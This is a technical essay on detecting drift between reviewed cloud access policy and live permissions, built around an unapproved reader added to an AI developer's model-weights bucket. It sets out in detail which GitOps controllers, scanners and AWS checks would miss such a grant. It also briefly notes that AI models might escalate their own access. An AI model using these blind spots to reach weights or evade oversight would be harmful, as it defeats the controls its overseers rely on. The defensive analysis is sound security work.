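# Detecting drift between declared access policy and live cloud permissions

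## Declared access policy, live permissions and how they come apart

Cloud permissions are the rules that determine who may do what with the computers and storage an organisation rents from a cloud provider. Many organisations write their approved rules in files, keep those files under version control (a system that records every edit and its author), and have a colleague review each edit before it takes effect. The reviewed text is the declared policy. The live permissions are the rules in force in the cloud at a given moment, and they alone determine whether a request succeeds. An administrator with enough access can change them from a web console without editing the files. Any resulting difference between the declared policy and the live permissions is called drift.

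### How a cloud decides who may read a file

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the parties that make requests are mostly users and roles. A user is a long-term identity for a person or program. A role is an identity with no fixed owner. People and programs take it on for a session, during which they have temporary credentials and the role's permissions. According to AWS's *How permissions and policies provide access management*, new users can access nothing in the account until someone gives them permission. The things they can be given access to are called resources, and include virtual machines, databases and storage buckets (named containers for files).

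Permission comes from a policy, a short document that states an effect (allow or deny), the actions and resources it covers, and sometimes a condition, such as the user having signed in with a second factor. AWS lists nine types of policy, but a few of them usually determine who can read a file. An identity-based policy is attached to a user, group or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may do what to it.

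Within a single AWS account, a policy attached to either the identity or the resource can grant access. If a bucket's policy grants read access to a role in the same account, that role can read the bucket even if none of its own policies mention the bucket. Across two accounts, both the identity's policy and the resource's policy have to allow the access.

Other policies grant nothing and only cap what the rest can grant. A service control policy caps what the users and roles in an account can do, and a resource control policy caps what anyone can do to the account's resources. The organisation's central administrators set both, for one account or many, and an individual account's administrators cannot lift them. They apply even to the account's root user, its most powerful login. A permissions boundary is a similar cap on one user or role, set inside the account.

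AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains how these pieces combine. Grants add up, caps intersect, and an explicit deny beats any allow. For a role and a bucket in the same account, the usual result is

effective permission = ((identity grants ∪ resource grants) ∩ caps) − explicit denies

where "caps" means the actions that every applicable cap permits. A worked case in AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* shows the last term at work. A user named Carlos Salazar has full rights over his own bucket and tries to save a file to a neighbouring bucket of logs. AWS looks for a deny that matches the request before it considers any allow, finds one, and refuses.

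The formula has exceptions, and some of them can hide a grant. A bucket policy can name one session of a role rather than the role itself, and the role's permissions boundary does not limit a grant made this way. Every role also has a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. Adding someone to that list lets them do everything the role can do, without changing any policy that mentions the bucket. The effective permission, meaning what someone can do once all the rules apply together, therefore has to be computed from several documents.

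### Three versions of the truth

Organisations that want to review their permissions often describe them in files that a tool then applies, which is called infrastructure as code. The dominant tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62%. An engineer edits the files and a colleague approves the edit. The command `terraform plan` then lists the changes that would make the cloud match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out.

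This arrangement leaves three descriptions of the same permissions. The declared files contain what the reviewers approved. The state file, which Terraform writes as it works, records the attributes of each resource it manages and links each entry in the declared files to a real object in the cloud. HashiCorp's *State* explains that Terraform refreshes this record against the real infrastructure before any operation. The record can therefore go stale between operations. Only the third description, the live cloud configuration, determines whether access is granted or refused.

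The live state is also the hardest to read. Yang and colleagues point out that the cloud has no central record of its own state, so a program has to query each resource separately and must already know that it exists. For permissions, this is now slightly overstated, because Google's Cloud Asset Inventory gathers resources and their access policies from a whole organisation into one searchable service and can show the effective policies on a resource. The inventory is still a copy, though, and while Google Cloud promises almost all updates within minutes, it warns that the inventory can, rarely, miss some.

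HashiCorp's tutorial *Run a refresh-only operation* uses a harmless example to show how the declared configuration, the state file and the cloud can come to differ. The reader creates a virtual machine through Terraform and then renames it by hand in the AWS console. The declared configuration and the state file still have the old name, while the cloud has the new one. A refresh-only run detects the mismatch and, once a person confirms, copies the new name into the state file without altering the machine. The state file now matches the cloud, but the declared configuration still has the old name. The reader then has to choose between updating the configuration to keep the new name and reapplying it to restore the old one.

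HashiCorp has defined drift in two ways. Its tutorial defines it as a mismatch between resources and the Terraform state. *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide that the company keeps for historical purposes, defines it as a mismatch between the real world and the configuration. The older definition is more useful for access control, because people review the configuration, while a refresh can bring the state file into line with a change that nobody approved. Even that definition is too narrow if it covers only what Terraform manages. A role or bucket that someone created by hand may be an unmanaged resource, which appears in no declared file, so Terraform has no entry to compare it with. A grant on such a bucket is also drift in the sense that matters for security, because it gives somebody access that no reviewer approved.

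### Why engineers bypass the files

Yang and colleagues give the fullest account of what causes drift. They interviewed staff at a major cloud provider while designing Nsync, a system that writes out-of-band changes back into the declared files. They describe engineers bypassing those files for ordinary reasons. During an incident, an engineer needs an immediate fix and uses tools that call the cloud directly. Someone tuning performance tries many settings, and writing and deploying code for each trial is far slower than clicking a button. Someone debugging a live system turns on extra logging or a temporary dashboard. These changes are legitimate, but they cause drift because nobody copies them back into the files afterwards.

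Some drift occurs without anyone taking a shortcut. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using AI agents to detect drift, also lists as causes automated software updates and bugs in the declared files, in Terraform-style plugins or in the cloud's own interfaces. In one example, a bug applies permissions to only some of the services that should have them. Such a bug leaves people with less access than the reviewers approved, which is a nuisance but not a security hole.

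Many organisations plan for emergencies with break-glass access, which lets an engineer skip normal approval on the understanding that someone will review the incident later. If that review never happens, or covers the outage but overlooks the permissions, the emergency grant stays live without appearing in the declared policy.

Most drift is therefore probably innocent. This is inferred from how ordinary the causes are, since neither paper counts how often each one occurs, and the examples that Yang and colleagues give concern scaling settings and diagnostics more than access. Still, it would be surprising if malicious changes made up more than a small fraction. An innocent grant and a malicious one can be the same edit. An engineer who opens a bucket to a colleague to end an outage and an administrator who opens it to an accomplice both add one line to one policy, and comparing files cannot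 reveal their different intentions.

### Why model weights raise the stakes

Quickly revoking a bad grant limits the harm for many resources, but it protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, only if nobody has copied them yet. Anyone with a copy can still run the model after the grant is revoked. An administrator who can edit permissions can add one role that lets an ally or a program download the whole model, and no reviewer sees the edit because it never passes through the declared files. The recipient then needs little else. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, named two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. One is computing power, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief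 might infer from them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two main threats from the models that AI companies use internally. One is that insiders, meaning employees or contractors with privileged access, may misuse, copy out or tamper with those models, possibly together with a foreign government or a criminal group. The guide separates copied weights from other harms because a copy is entirely outside the developer's control, and whoever has it can train away its safety measures. The other threat is misbehaviour by the AI itself, and the guide asks developers to report whether their models can escalate their own access. This is also relevant to cloud permissions, since a program that can edit permissions effectively has an administrator's powers.

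RAND reached a similar view of insiders after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts disagreed about many things, including the feasibility of physical break-ins and supply-chain attacks, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes one remedy from RAND's work, which is to reduce the number of people authorised to reach sensitive systems. Drift can undo that measure without anyone noticing, because a head count based on the declared policy leaves out people who gained access outside it. The concern extends to senior leaders as well as junior staff with too many privileges. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, observes that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls and may influence internal reviews.

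The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which also counted leaks, had already listed at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had permanently escaped the developer's control. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights. The charge, if it holds up, is evidence that a leading developer has had a spy on its staff, but not that anyone has used a cloud permission to steal a model. The case for worrying about such a grant rests more on how easy it would be to make and how little could be done afterwards than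 on any known instance.

### Two approved roles and a third

Suppose an AI developer keeps the weights of its newest model in a storage bucket. The weights take up 2 TB, a plausible size given RAND's 2024 estimate that frontier models need terabytes of storage. The declared policy lets two roles read the bucket, one for the engineers who train the model and one for the servers that run it. An administrator then uses the cloud console to add a third role to the bucket's live policy.

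This is an out-of-band grant, one made directly in the cloud and outside the review process. The third role and the bucket belong to the same account, so the edit alone now lets anyone who can assume that role copy the model, unless a cap or an explicit deny blocks it. If Terraform manages the bucket's policy, the number of approved readers in each version of the policy changes as follows.

| Moment | Declared files | State file | Live bucket policy |
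|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 roles | 2 roles | 2 roles |
| Just after the edit | 2 roles | 2 roles | 3 roles |
| After a confirmed refresh-only run | 2 roles | 3 roles | 3 roles |
| After someone reapplies the declared files | 2 roles | 2 roles | 2 roles |

The permissions are safe again in the last row, but the table does not show whether the weights were copied before then.

People who run such systems hold three views on how to handle drift. Some want software to repeatedly compare the cloud with the declared files and overwrite any unreviewed changes. Others want a scanner to read the live permissions at intervals and report each difference to people, who then decide what to do. A third group wants to watch the provider's change log, which records calls that alter resources or permissions, and respond as soon as a permission changes.

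The choice between detection methods depends on which out-of-band grants each would miss, how soon after a grant takes effect a responsible person would learn of it, and whether the administrator who made the grant could also silence the warning.

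## The case for overwriting unreviewed changes automatically

Engineers who want software to overwrite unreviewed changes mostly follow GitOps, a method based on Git, the most widely used version control system. A program called a GitOps controller repeatedly compares the running system with the approved files in a Git repository and changes the system to match them. Once a reviewed edit reaches those files, the controller applies it.

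If an administrator grants access in the cloud console without adding it to the policy files, the controller removes the grant at the next check, within minutes. Nobody has to read an alert, judge whether it matters or be at work when it arrives. The controller removes unreviewed grants regardless of motive, and an engineer with a good reason for the access can still request it through review.

Alexis Richardson coined the term GitOps while running the software company Weaveworks. In an interview, Software Engineering Daily's *GitOps* (2018), Richardson argues that operators can never know the actual state of a large system, only what their monitoring shows them. They should therefore keep comparing the observed state with the desired one and correcting any differences, an idea Richardson traces to CFEngine, a tool from 1993. In a later interview, Software Engineering Radio's *Alexis Richardson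 on GitOps* (2020), Richardson adds that a script working through a list of changes can fail halfway and leave everyone unsure what state the system is in, whereas a controller keeps trying until no differences remain. Richardson also recalls that after an engineer accidentally wiped out Weaveworks' entire production system, colleagues rebuilt it from the files in about 45 minutes.

That recovery is good evidence that complete files can restore a system, but it has little bearing on bad grants. The user testimonials published by OpenGitOps, the project behind the method's formal principles, have little bearing on them either. An engineer at the financial technology company Plaid, for example, is confident that production matches Git and credits drift prevention with avoiding many problems, but doesn't say how many unapproved grants a controller removed. The case for automatic restoration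 rests more on how the mechanism works than on measured results.

### How the alert dropped out of the principles

The earliest accounts of GitOps paired correction with an alert. RedMonk's *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?* (2017) summarises Weaveworks' original post. The company described its whole system in one Git repository and made operational changes through pull requests, which are proposed edits that colleagues review before merging. Some of its tools posted any divergence to the chat service Slack, and others corrected it. This included access rules from the start, since Weaveworks used Terraform to manage its storage buckets and AWS roles. In a Weaveworks talk, *GitOps*, Dmitrichenko (2017) gave the possible responses to an ad hoc change as "alert/undo". Fernandes (2018), in *Hands-on Gitops*, listed four principles, the last of which was that software agents "ensure correctness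 and alert on divergence".

In 2021 a working group founded by Amazon, GitHub, Red Hat, Weaveworks and others agreed on a new version of the GitOps principles, which Garfield and Rigby (2021) explain in *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care*. Engineers must write the desired state declaratively, describing the result rather than the steps to reach it, and store it in versions that nobody can alter afterwards. Software agents must pull it from that store automatically and "continuously observe actual system state and attempt to apply the desired state". Garfield and Rigby make clear that this last principle covers drift, and they note that the desired state often includes configuration for data access.

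The new wording has no alert in it. A tool can satisfy all four principles and tell nobody that it has removed a grant.

### How Flux and Argo CD compare files with a cluster

The two best-known controllers, Flux and Argo CD, are open-source programs for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes keeps a record, called an object, of each thing it manages. Each object has fields, such as the number of copies of a program that should be running.

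Flux's *Kustomization*, a reference page, sets out the loop:

1. Flux fetches the current files from the repository.
2. It builds from them the full set of objects that the cluster should contain.
3. It submits those objects to the cluster as a trial, known as a server-side apply dry-run. The cluster's server works out what each live object would become but saves nothing. Any difference from the present object is drift.
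4. Where there is drift, Flux applies the objects for real, which reverts edits that people have made by hand.
5. If the operator has switched on pruning, Flux deletes objects that it applied earlier and that the files no longer contain.

A new version of the files starts this loop immediately, but a hand edit to a live object isn't handled until a timer runs out. Flux's introductory example sets the timer to ten minutes, and its suggested production settings set it to an hour.

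In Argo CD, a repository server generates the desired objects from the files, and an application controller compares them with the live ones. If they differ, the controller marks the application as out of sync. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that an operator can have new versions of the files applied automatically, but that a change to the live cluster does not trigger a correction unless the operator also turns on a separate option, self-healing. Without it, Argo CD does not reapply a version that it has already applied successfully, so a hand edit stays in place until somebody starts a sync or merges another change. An organisation could therefore turn on automatic sync and wrongly believe that Argo CD would undo changes made directly to the cluster.

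Argo CD detects live changes sooner than it detects changes in Git. By default it polls the repository every two to three minutes, though the Git host can also notify it. Live changes don't have to wait for a poll because, according to Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization*, it refreshes an application whenever one of the application's resources changes. With self-healing on, Argo CD then waits five seconds by default before it tries to restore the version in Git.

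Pruning is off by default in Argo CD. If each grant is its own object and reviewers revoke one by deleting it from the files, Argo CD leaves the live grant in place, and the person keeps access until someone prunes it.

### From a Kubernetes object to a cloud permission

A bucket policy is stored in AWS, not in the cluster, so neither controller can compare it with a file directly. Add-ons make this possible by representing a cloud resource as a Kubernetes object. Richardson told Software Engineering Radio in 2020 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure had all done this for their cloud services. Google's add-on is Config Connector, and the open-source Crossplane covers several clouds. An object might hold the text of a bucket's policy, for example. The add-on reads the live policy with its own cloud credentials, compares it with the object and rewrites the live policy if the two differ.

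Two loops then maintain the permission. Argo CD or Flux keeps the object matched to the file, and the add-on keeps the cloud matched to the object.

Automatic overwriting removes an out-of-band grant only if the declared object lists every grant on the resource. Config Connector has one kind of object that does this, and the add-on removes any grant missing from the list. Another kind declares a single grant. The add-on ensures that this grant exists but leaves others alone, so an unreviewed grant would survive.

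Suppose the AI developer from the earlier example declares the complete policy of its weights bucket, with the two approved roles, and manages it through Crossplane. An administrator could add a third role in any of three places.

| Where the administrator adds the third role | What detects a difference | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The bucket's policy, in the AWS console | The add-on | The add-on writes back the policy with two roles at its next check |
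| The Kubernetes object that represents the policy | Argo CD or Flux | The add-on grants access to the third role. Flux restores the object at its next check. Argo CD restores it within seconds if self-healing is on, and otherwise only marks it as out of sync |
| The declared file in the Git repository | Nothing | Both loops put the third role in place and keep it there |

In the console case, the Kubernetes object never changes, so Argo CD still shows the policy as in sync. Its quick reaction to live changes doesn't help, because the delay depends on how often the add-on reads AWS. Once the add-on restores the old policy, AWS refuses the third role's further requests. The advocates' claim therefore holds for the most obvious version of the attack, if the object lists every grant and the add-on checks often. The remaining objections concern what else a controller would undo, what people would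 fail to learn, and how much power the controller itself needs.

### Emergency fixes and emergency revocations

Engineers often edit live settings by hand because something has broken, and a controller can undo their fix in the middle of the incident. Advocates reply that the engineer should put the fix in the files, which takes as long as one quick review, or pause the controller. Flux has separate settings for suspending correction for a whole group of objects and for a single object. Anyone who can pause the controller can also stop it from removing a bad grant. Richardson concedes that GitOps does not handle unpredictable failures very well and that engineers need debugging tools for them.

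This objection is stronger for settings such as server capacity than for access to model weights. Outages will seldom require granting new read access to the weights bucket. For those that do, the developer can include a break-glass role in the declared policy, which responders could use without editing the policy.

Critics worry too little about the reverse case, in which a controller restores access that someone has deliberately removed. Suppose someone steals credentials for the approved training role, and the security team responds by deleting that role from the live bucket policy. The files still list the role, so the add-on gives the thief access to the weights again at its next check. To prevent this, the team has to change the files first, pause both loops, or block the role with something that neither loop manages, such as an organisation-level deny. A developer that relies on automatic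 restoration needs to have rehearsed this, because the team's natural first move is to edit the policy in the console, and the controller will silently reverse that edit.

### When two programs keep correcting each other

A controller can also conflict with other software. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules*, which announces a new feature, describes a case its writer dealt with. The declared files set a high number of running copies for an application, while an autoscaler adjusted that number to demand and had a much lower minimum. At every check, Flux raised the number to the declared value. The extra copies did not fit on the small cluster, so another program added a machine. Moments later the autoscaler cut the number again, which left the new machine idle, and the other program removed it. The cycle repeated at every check until it became a SEV2 incident, commonly the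 second most serious class of failure at a company.

Each program was working as designed, but two of them had authority over the same field. Before the new feature, Flux users could only turn off drift correction for a whole group of objects or exclude an entire object, and either choice also removed protection from fields that were not in conflict. The new ignore rules apply to single fields. A rule gives the path of a field and, optionally, a description of the objects it applies to. Without that description, the rule covers the field on every object in the group.

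Kubernetes records which program manages each field, and Flux uses this record when it next applies an object with an ignored field. If another program manages the field through server-side apply, Flux omits the field from its update and stops managing it. If only Flux manages the field this way, it copies the live value into its update, which preserves even a value set by hand. A change to an ignored field does not by itself make Flux apply the object.

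### An ignore rule on a permission field

Many companies use software that grants access for an hour or two and then withdraws it. Such a tool can conflict with Flux as an autoscaler does. If the tool writes its temporary grants into the Kubernetes object for the bucket's policy, Flux will remove them, and an engineer may well add an ignore rule to end the conflict.

If the add-on stores the whole policy as one text field, an ignore rule meant to exempt one temporary role has to exempt the entire policy. If an administrator then adds a third role to the object, Flux does not revert the change, and the add-on applies it in AWS. Flux's preview command follows ignore rules too, so it does not list the difference. Reviewers also cannot revoke access through the files, because Flux does not update an ignored field from Git while another program owns it. The Flux project recommends the feature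 for setting an initial value that another program then takes over. For a bucket of model weights, the approved list of readers would be only an initial value.

An edit made in the AWS console would still fail, since the rule affects only the comparison between file and object. Argo CD can similarly ignore a particular field or every difference that a named program causes, and an operator can set this for the whole installation. By default, changes to fields excluded system-wide also stop triggering a refresh.

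Ignore rules are still reasonable for autoscalers, but one that affects a permission should get the same review as a grant. For permissions, it is safer to put a role for temporary access in the declared bucket policy and let the other tool control who may assume it. The policy then stays fully declared, though someone has to check who can assume that role.

### A grant that disappears before anyone asks about it

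Advocates count it as a strength that automatic overwriting removes an out-of-band grant without anyone having to notice it, but this is also a weakness when the grant gives access to model weights. If the third role existed for ten minutes, the developer needs to know whether anyone used it to read the bucket, and nobody will check if nobody knows the grant existed. The administrator who made the grant also keeps the same job and powers, and could add the role again after each correction, copying part of the weights every time.

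Advocates can fairly reply that restoration does not destroy the evidence. The cloud provider's change log should still contain the administrator's edit and the add-on's reversal of it. The controllers keep records too. Argo CD's *Security* says that the program emits an event when an application goes out of sync and names the person responsible for an action where it can, and that other tools can store these events for longer. It also cautions that the Git history does not correspond one-to-one with what happened in the cluster. An out-of-band grant never enters the Git history. In the console case, Argo CD also emits no out-of-sync event, because the object still matches the file.

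So the evidence exists, but someone has to look for it. The remedy is to run an alert alongside the correction, as Weaveworks did in 2017, and the OpenGitOps principles allow this. Silent correction is probably an acceptable default for most resources, given how much drift is innocent. But a correction to the weights bucket should always alert someone other than the administrator who made the change, because removing the grant deals with only part of the harm.

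### Who controls the controller

A program that can restore any permission can also grant any permission. By default, Flux applies files with cluster administrator powers, and Argo CD uses a role that is about as powerful. Operators can limit Flux to an account that covers only one part of the cluster. Argo CD needs to read the whole cluster, but operators can restrict its write access to selected parts. For cloud permissions, the add-on's credentials matter more, because they must allow it to rewrite the weights bucket's policy. Anyone who obtains those credentials can add a reader directly.

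The repository is an easier route because an attacker doesn't need stolen credentials from the cluster. Argo CD's security page warns that someone with unauthorised write access to a trusted repository can change what Argo CD deploys, or delete entries so that it removes live resources. The files can also refer to material in other repositories, including ones that the operator never approved and cannot easily search or audit. A reviewer might therefore approve a harmless-looking line that points to content stored elsewhere, which can change later. If a defender uses the console to remove a grant that was added through the repository, the controller restores it.

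Richardson acknowledged the problem in 2018, telling Software Engineering Daily that GitOps does not settle who may update the repositories. The defence is that GitOps moves the security boundary to a place that is easier to manage. Without it, the server that builds the software often holds production credentials, so whoever controls that server may control production. With GitOps, a controller inside the cluster fetches changes, and the build server needs no access to the cluster. A Git host can also require a second person to approve every edit, which an ordinary console session does not.

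The defence is sound only if administrators lose direct write access when the controller gains it. A developer that installs a controller but still lets its administrators edit bucket policies by hand has added a powerful identity without removing any. It could instead use an organisation-level rule to let only the controller's role change the weights bucket's policy. As long as the account's administrators cannot assume that role, AWS would then refuse their console edits, and an administrator who wanted to add a reader would have to get the change past a reviewer or compromise the controller.

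## The case for scanning live permissions and reporting differences to people

A scanner reads the live settings, compares them with some standard and reports any differences to a person, who decides what to do. An advantage over automatic restoration is that a scanner needs only read access, while restoration needs a controller that can rewrite the policies it protects. Someone who steals the scanner's credentials can learn a lot about the company's permissions but cannot add a reader to the weights bucket.

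A scanner also can't break production. When the autoscaler and Flux kept overriding each other's changes, a scanner would have sent the same report repeatedly while the servers stayed up. It wouldn't undo an emergency revocation either, though it might report that an approved reader is missing.

Scanning can also cover resources that no file describes. Suppose an administrator copies the weights into a new bucket and gives an accomplice access to it. A controller has nothing to restore, because no file describes the new bucket. A scanner that lists every bucket in the account will find it. This is probably the best argument for scanning when protecting model weights, since a copy is worth as much as the original.

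The last argument is that people can use judgement. A person can ask the engineer the reason for a change, which comparing files cannot reveal, and check the answer against the incident record. This helps only if the scanner reports the grant, and many scanners would not report the third role.

### How AWS Config checks a bucket policy

AWS Config is Amazon's service for recording how cloud resources are set up and testing them against rules. AWS's documentation describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

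1. When someone turns the service on, it discovers the supported resources in the account and saves a description of each, called a configuration item. By default it does this for every supported resource in the region (one of AWS's geographic groups of data centres), whether or not a declared file mentions it.
2. When a resource changes, the configuration recorder reads it again through the cloud's own "describe" and "list" commands. It also reads related resources. If an engineer removes a firewall rule, for example, it re-reads the virtual machines that use the firewall.
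3. The recorder saves the result as a new configuration item and keeps the older ones, which gives the resource a history.
4. A rule, which is a small program, examines the resource's configuration and returns a verdict of compliant or noncompliant. Some rules run after a change and others run on a timer.
5. If the verdict differs from the previous one, Config sends a notification.

In the running example, the recorder saves an item listing three roles in the bucket's policy, where the previous item listed two. The rule in step 4 determines whether anyone is told that this is a problem.

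In step 5, a bucket that already fails a rule can gain another unapproved reader without triggering a second compliance notification, because its status is still noncompliant. Config can also send a message about every changed item, but then someone has to pick out the important changes from the routine ones.

Operators can limit which resources the AWS Config recorder covers or have it record only once a day. According to AWS, Config records when a resource outside that scope is created or deleted but almost nothing about its settings in between, so a new grant would not appear in its records.

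### "No public buckets" and a list of approved readers

Many ready-made rules test for mistakes that would be bad in any company, such as a bucket that anyone on the internet can read. D'Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, explains how AWS defines "public" for its feature that blocks public access. The analysis identifies the trusted entities that a policy names, such as individual accounts, networks or users. If the policy grants access beyond that small set, for instance through a careless wildcard, AWS considers it public. AWS wanted customers to be able to turn the feature on with one click, so the definition could not require any information from them.

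A rule written without customer input cannot include the customer's list of approved readers. The administrator's third role is a single named identity, so it doesn't make the bucket more public, and the rule passes the bucket. A comparable rule from the security company Snyk looks for wildcard access and would presumably pass it too.

Testing the declared policy requires a rule that contains the approved list. AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-grantee-check* describes one that takes a list of identities and marks a bucket noncompliant if its policy grants access to anyone else. With the two approved roles on the list, a policy that names either or both of them passes, and a policy that adds the third role fails. The rule checks only for excess access, which is reasonable for a security check, but it doesn't detect when an approved reader has lost access.

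This works only while the rule's list matches the reviewed file. If somebody types the list by hand, it becomes another description of the same permissions and can drift like the others. Generating the list from the declared file avoids this. The rule also accepts patterns in place of exact names, and a pattern that covers every role in the account would approve the third role.

A larger gap is that the rule checks only the bucket's policy. It even passes a bucket that has no policy. If the administrator let the third role read the bucket by attaching a policy to that role, without changing the bucket's policy, the rule would still return "compliant".

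Another ready-made rule takes an entire bucket policy as the upper limit, which seems closer to what the AI developer needs. But according to AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-not-more-permissive*, the rule checks permissions between accounts, so it seems not to cover a third role in the bucket's own account. The reference policy is also limited to 1,024 characters.

Companies can write their own rules instead, either as short policies in a language called Guard or as programs that run on AWS's Lambda service. Guard suits simple comparisons, such as whether a setting appears on an allowed list. A Lambda rule could fetch the declared file from the repository, collect the policies attached to roles as well as the bucket's own, and compare them all. The developer would have to maintain that program and correctly reproduce AWS's evaluation logic, with all its exceptions.

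### Testing whether one policy permits more than another

Comparing lists of names stops working once policies contain wildcards, conditions and denies, because two documents that look different can grant the same access. AWS built a tool called Zelkova for this problem. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it turns a policy into a logical formula about who makes a request, what action they want and which resource they want it on. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

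allowed = (any allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(any deny statement matches)

A program called an SMT solver then searches for a request that makes a given formula true, or proves that none exists. This covers all possible requests without trying them one by one.

One example compares two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everybody read every file in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. The solver proves that X implies Y, meaning Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because Y also lets strangers read the class roster.

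Drift can be tested the same way. Let D be the declared bucket policy and L the live one, both limited to reading the weights:

D: who = training role ∨ who = serving role

L: who = training role ∨ who = serving role ∨ who = third role

If the declared policy allows everything that the live policy allows, the live policy grants nothing that the reviewers did not approve. Here it does not, because the live policy gives the third role access that the declared policy does not allow.

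AWS offers this comparison to customers. Its *Checks for validating policies* describes a check for whether an edited policy grants new access compared with a reference policy. The check is meant for people editing policies, but a scheduled job could use the declared policy as the reference and submit the live one as the edit. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolves 99% of policy queries in under 160 milliseconds.

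Luttrell's *Check that a resource policy only grants access to specific principals for specific actions* (2023), a reference policy in AWS's sample repository, is close to the running example. It lists two privileged roles, and a bucket policy that lets any other role upload files fails the check. The check tests only uploading, so one of the sample's own example policies passes even though it lets an unlisted role read the bucket. A developer protecting weights would have to change the action to reading. According to the sample, a policy attached to an identity may also grant access that the check cannot detect.

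### Drift checks in Terraform

A team that already uses Terraform can get drift reports without writing rules, because the declared files serve as the standard. HashiCorp's *Health* describes how this works in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service. The service periodically makes an ordinary Terraform plan without applying it. If Terraform manages the weights bucket's whole policy, the plan proposes to remove the third role, and the service displays a drift warning but leaves the role in place until a person acts.

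HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* recommends a refresh-only plan when someone suspects an outside change, but that plan compares the live attributes only with the state file. After someone accepts a refresh that includes the third role, a refresh-only plan no longer shows a difference, while an ordinary plan still does.

Even an ordinary Terraform plan can miss a permission granted to a role that Terraform manages. HashiCorp distinguishes configuration drift, where an outside change contradicts the declared files, from state drift, where the change doesn't contradict them. Its health checks do not detect state drift. For example, a Terraform file can declare the attachment of one policy to a role as a separate entry. If an administrator attaches a second policy to that role by hand, the declared entry is still accurate, so the plan proposes no correction.

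Engineers can also configure Terraform to ignore an attribute. In an example from HashiCorp's older drift guide, the declared file and the live virtual machine have different system images, but Terraform reports that the infrastructure is up to date because the file includes an instruction to ignore the image. The same instruction on a bucket's policy would hide the third role.

HCP Terraform partly addresses this with check blocks, which are custom tests that the service repeats after deployment and that can query live objects Terraform does not manage. An engineer could write one that fails whenever the weights bucket's live policy names an unapproved reader. But the engineer has to know which bucket to query, so the test would not find a copy of the weights in a bucket nobody knew about.

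### Drift reports that depend on a security rule

A posture scanner reads live settings across a company's cloud accounts and reports those that break a rule. Some scanners also compare the live settings with the declared files. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex Cloud, for example, matches each block of a Terraform or CloudFormation file (CloudFormation is AWS's equivalent of Terraform) to a live resource, usually using a tag, and checks both against security rules.

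According to Palo Alto Networks' *IaC Drift Detection scans* (2025), Cortex reports drift only when the live resource breaks a security or compliance rule that its declared version does not break. Most differences between files and cloud therefore produce no report. With the rule "no public buckets", the results would be:

| Change to the live bucket | Declared version breaks the rule | Live version breaks the rule | Drift reported |
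|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator adds a third named role | No | No | No |
| An administrator opens the bucket to everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator adds a role to a bucket that the files already make public | Yes | Yes | No |
| An administrator closes a bucket that the files make public | Yes | No | No |

In the running example, shown in the top row, nobody reviewed the third role, but general rules that allow a bucket to have two named readers also allow three. Cortex would report the role only if it had a rule containing the approved list. It would need one version of that rule for declared files and another for live resources, because it calculates drift only where it can pair the two versions.

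Palo Alto Networks says the filter separates security problems from expected operational differences, which is sensible for most resources. A team that received a report for every changed tag would soon stop reading the reports. But on the same page, the company promises to detect "unauthorized changes", including edits made in the console, and a customer could easily take this to mean all of them. Cortex tests whether a change made the resource less safe by a general standard. The safety of a bucket of weights depends on who approved each reader, which a general standard doesn't cover.

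### Finding everyone who could read the bucket

Another way to scan is to find out who can reach a resource and let people judge whether they should. AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer to do this in December 2019. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that customers struggled to define a "correct" policy precisely enough for Zelkova to test it. The team therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?"

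In one example, a policy allows requests from network A, network B or organisation 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Network and organisation each have three possible values, counting "any other", which makes nine combinations, and the policy allows five of them. Access Analyzer's algorithm starts with the broadest description, any network and any organisation, and narrows it only when narrower descriptions would account for all the access. It produces three findings: network A, organisation 2, and network B together with organisation 1. Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one finding, so a reviewer who accepts all three has accepted the whole policy.

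The team tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complicated policies from a random sample of 1,387 in use. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one. The test measured speed and brevity, but not whether reviewers then spotted the access they should have refused.

External analysis, the original form of Access Analyzer, looks for access from outside a zone of trust, which the customer sets as either an account or an entire organisation. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the service treats any sharing within that zone as safe and produces no finding for it. The third role belongs to the same account as the weights bucket, so it is inside the zone whichever option the developer chose, and external analysis doesn't report its access.

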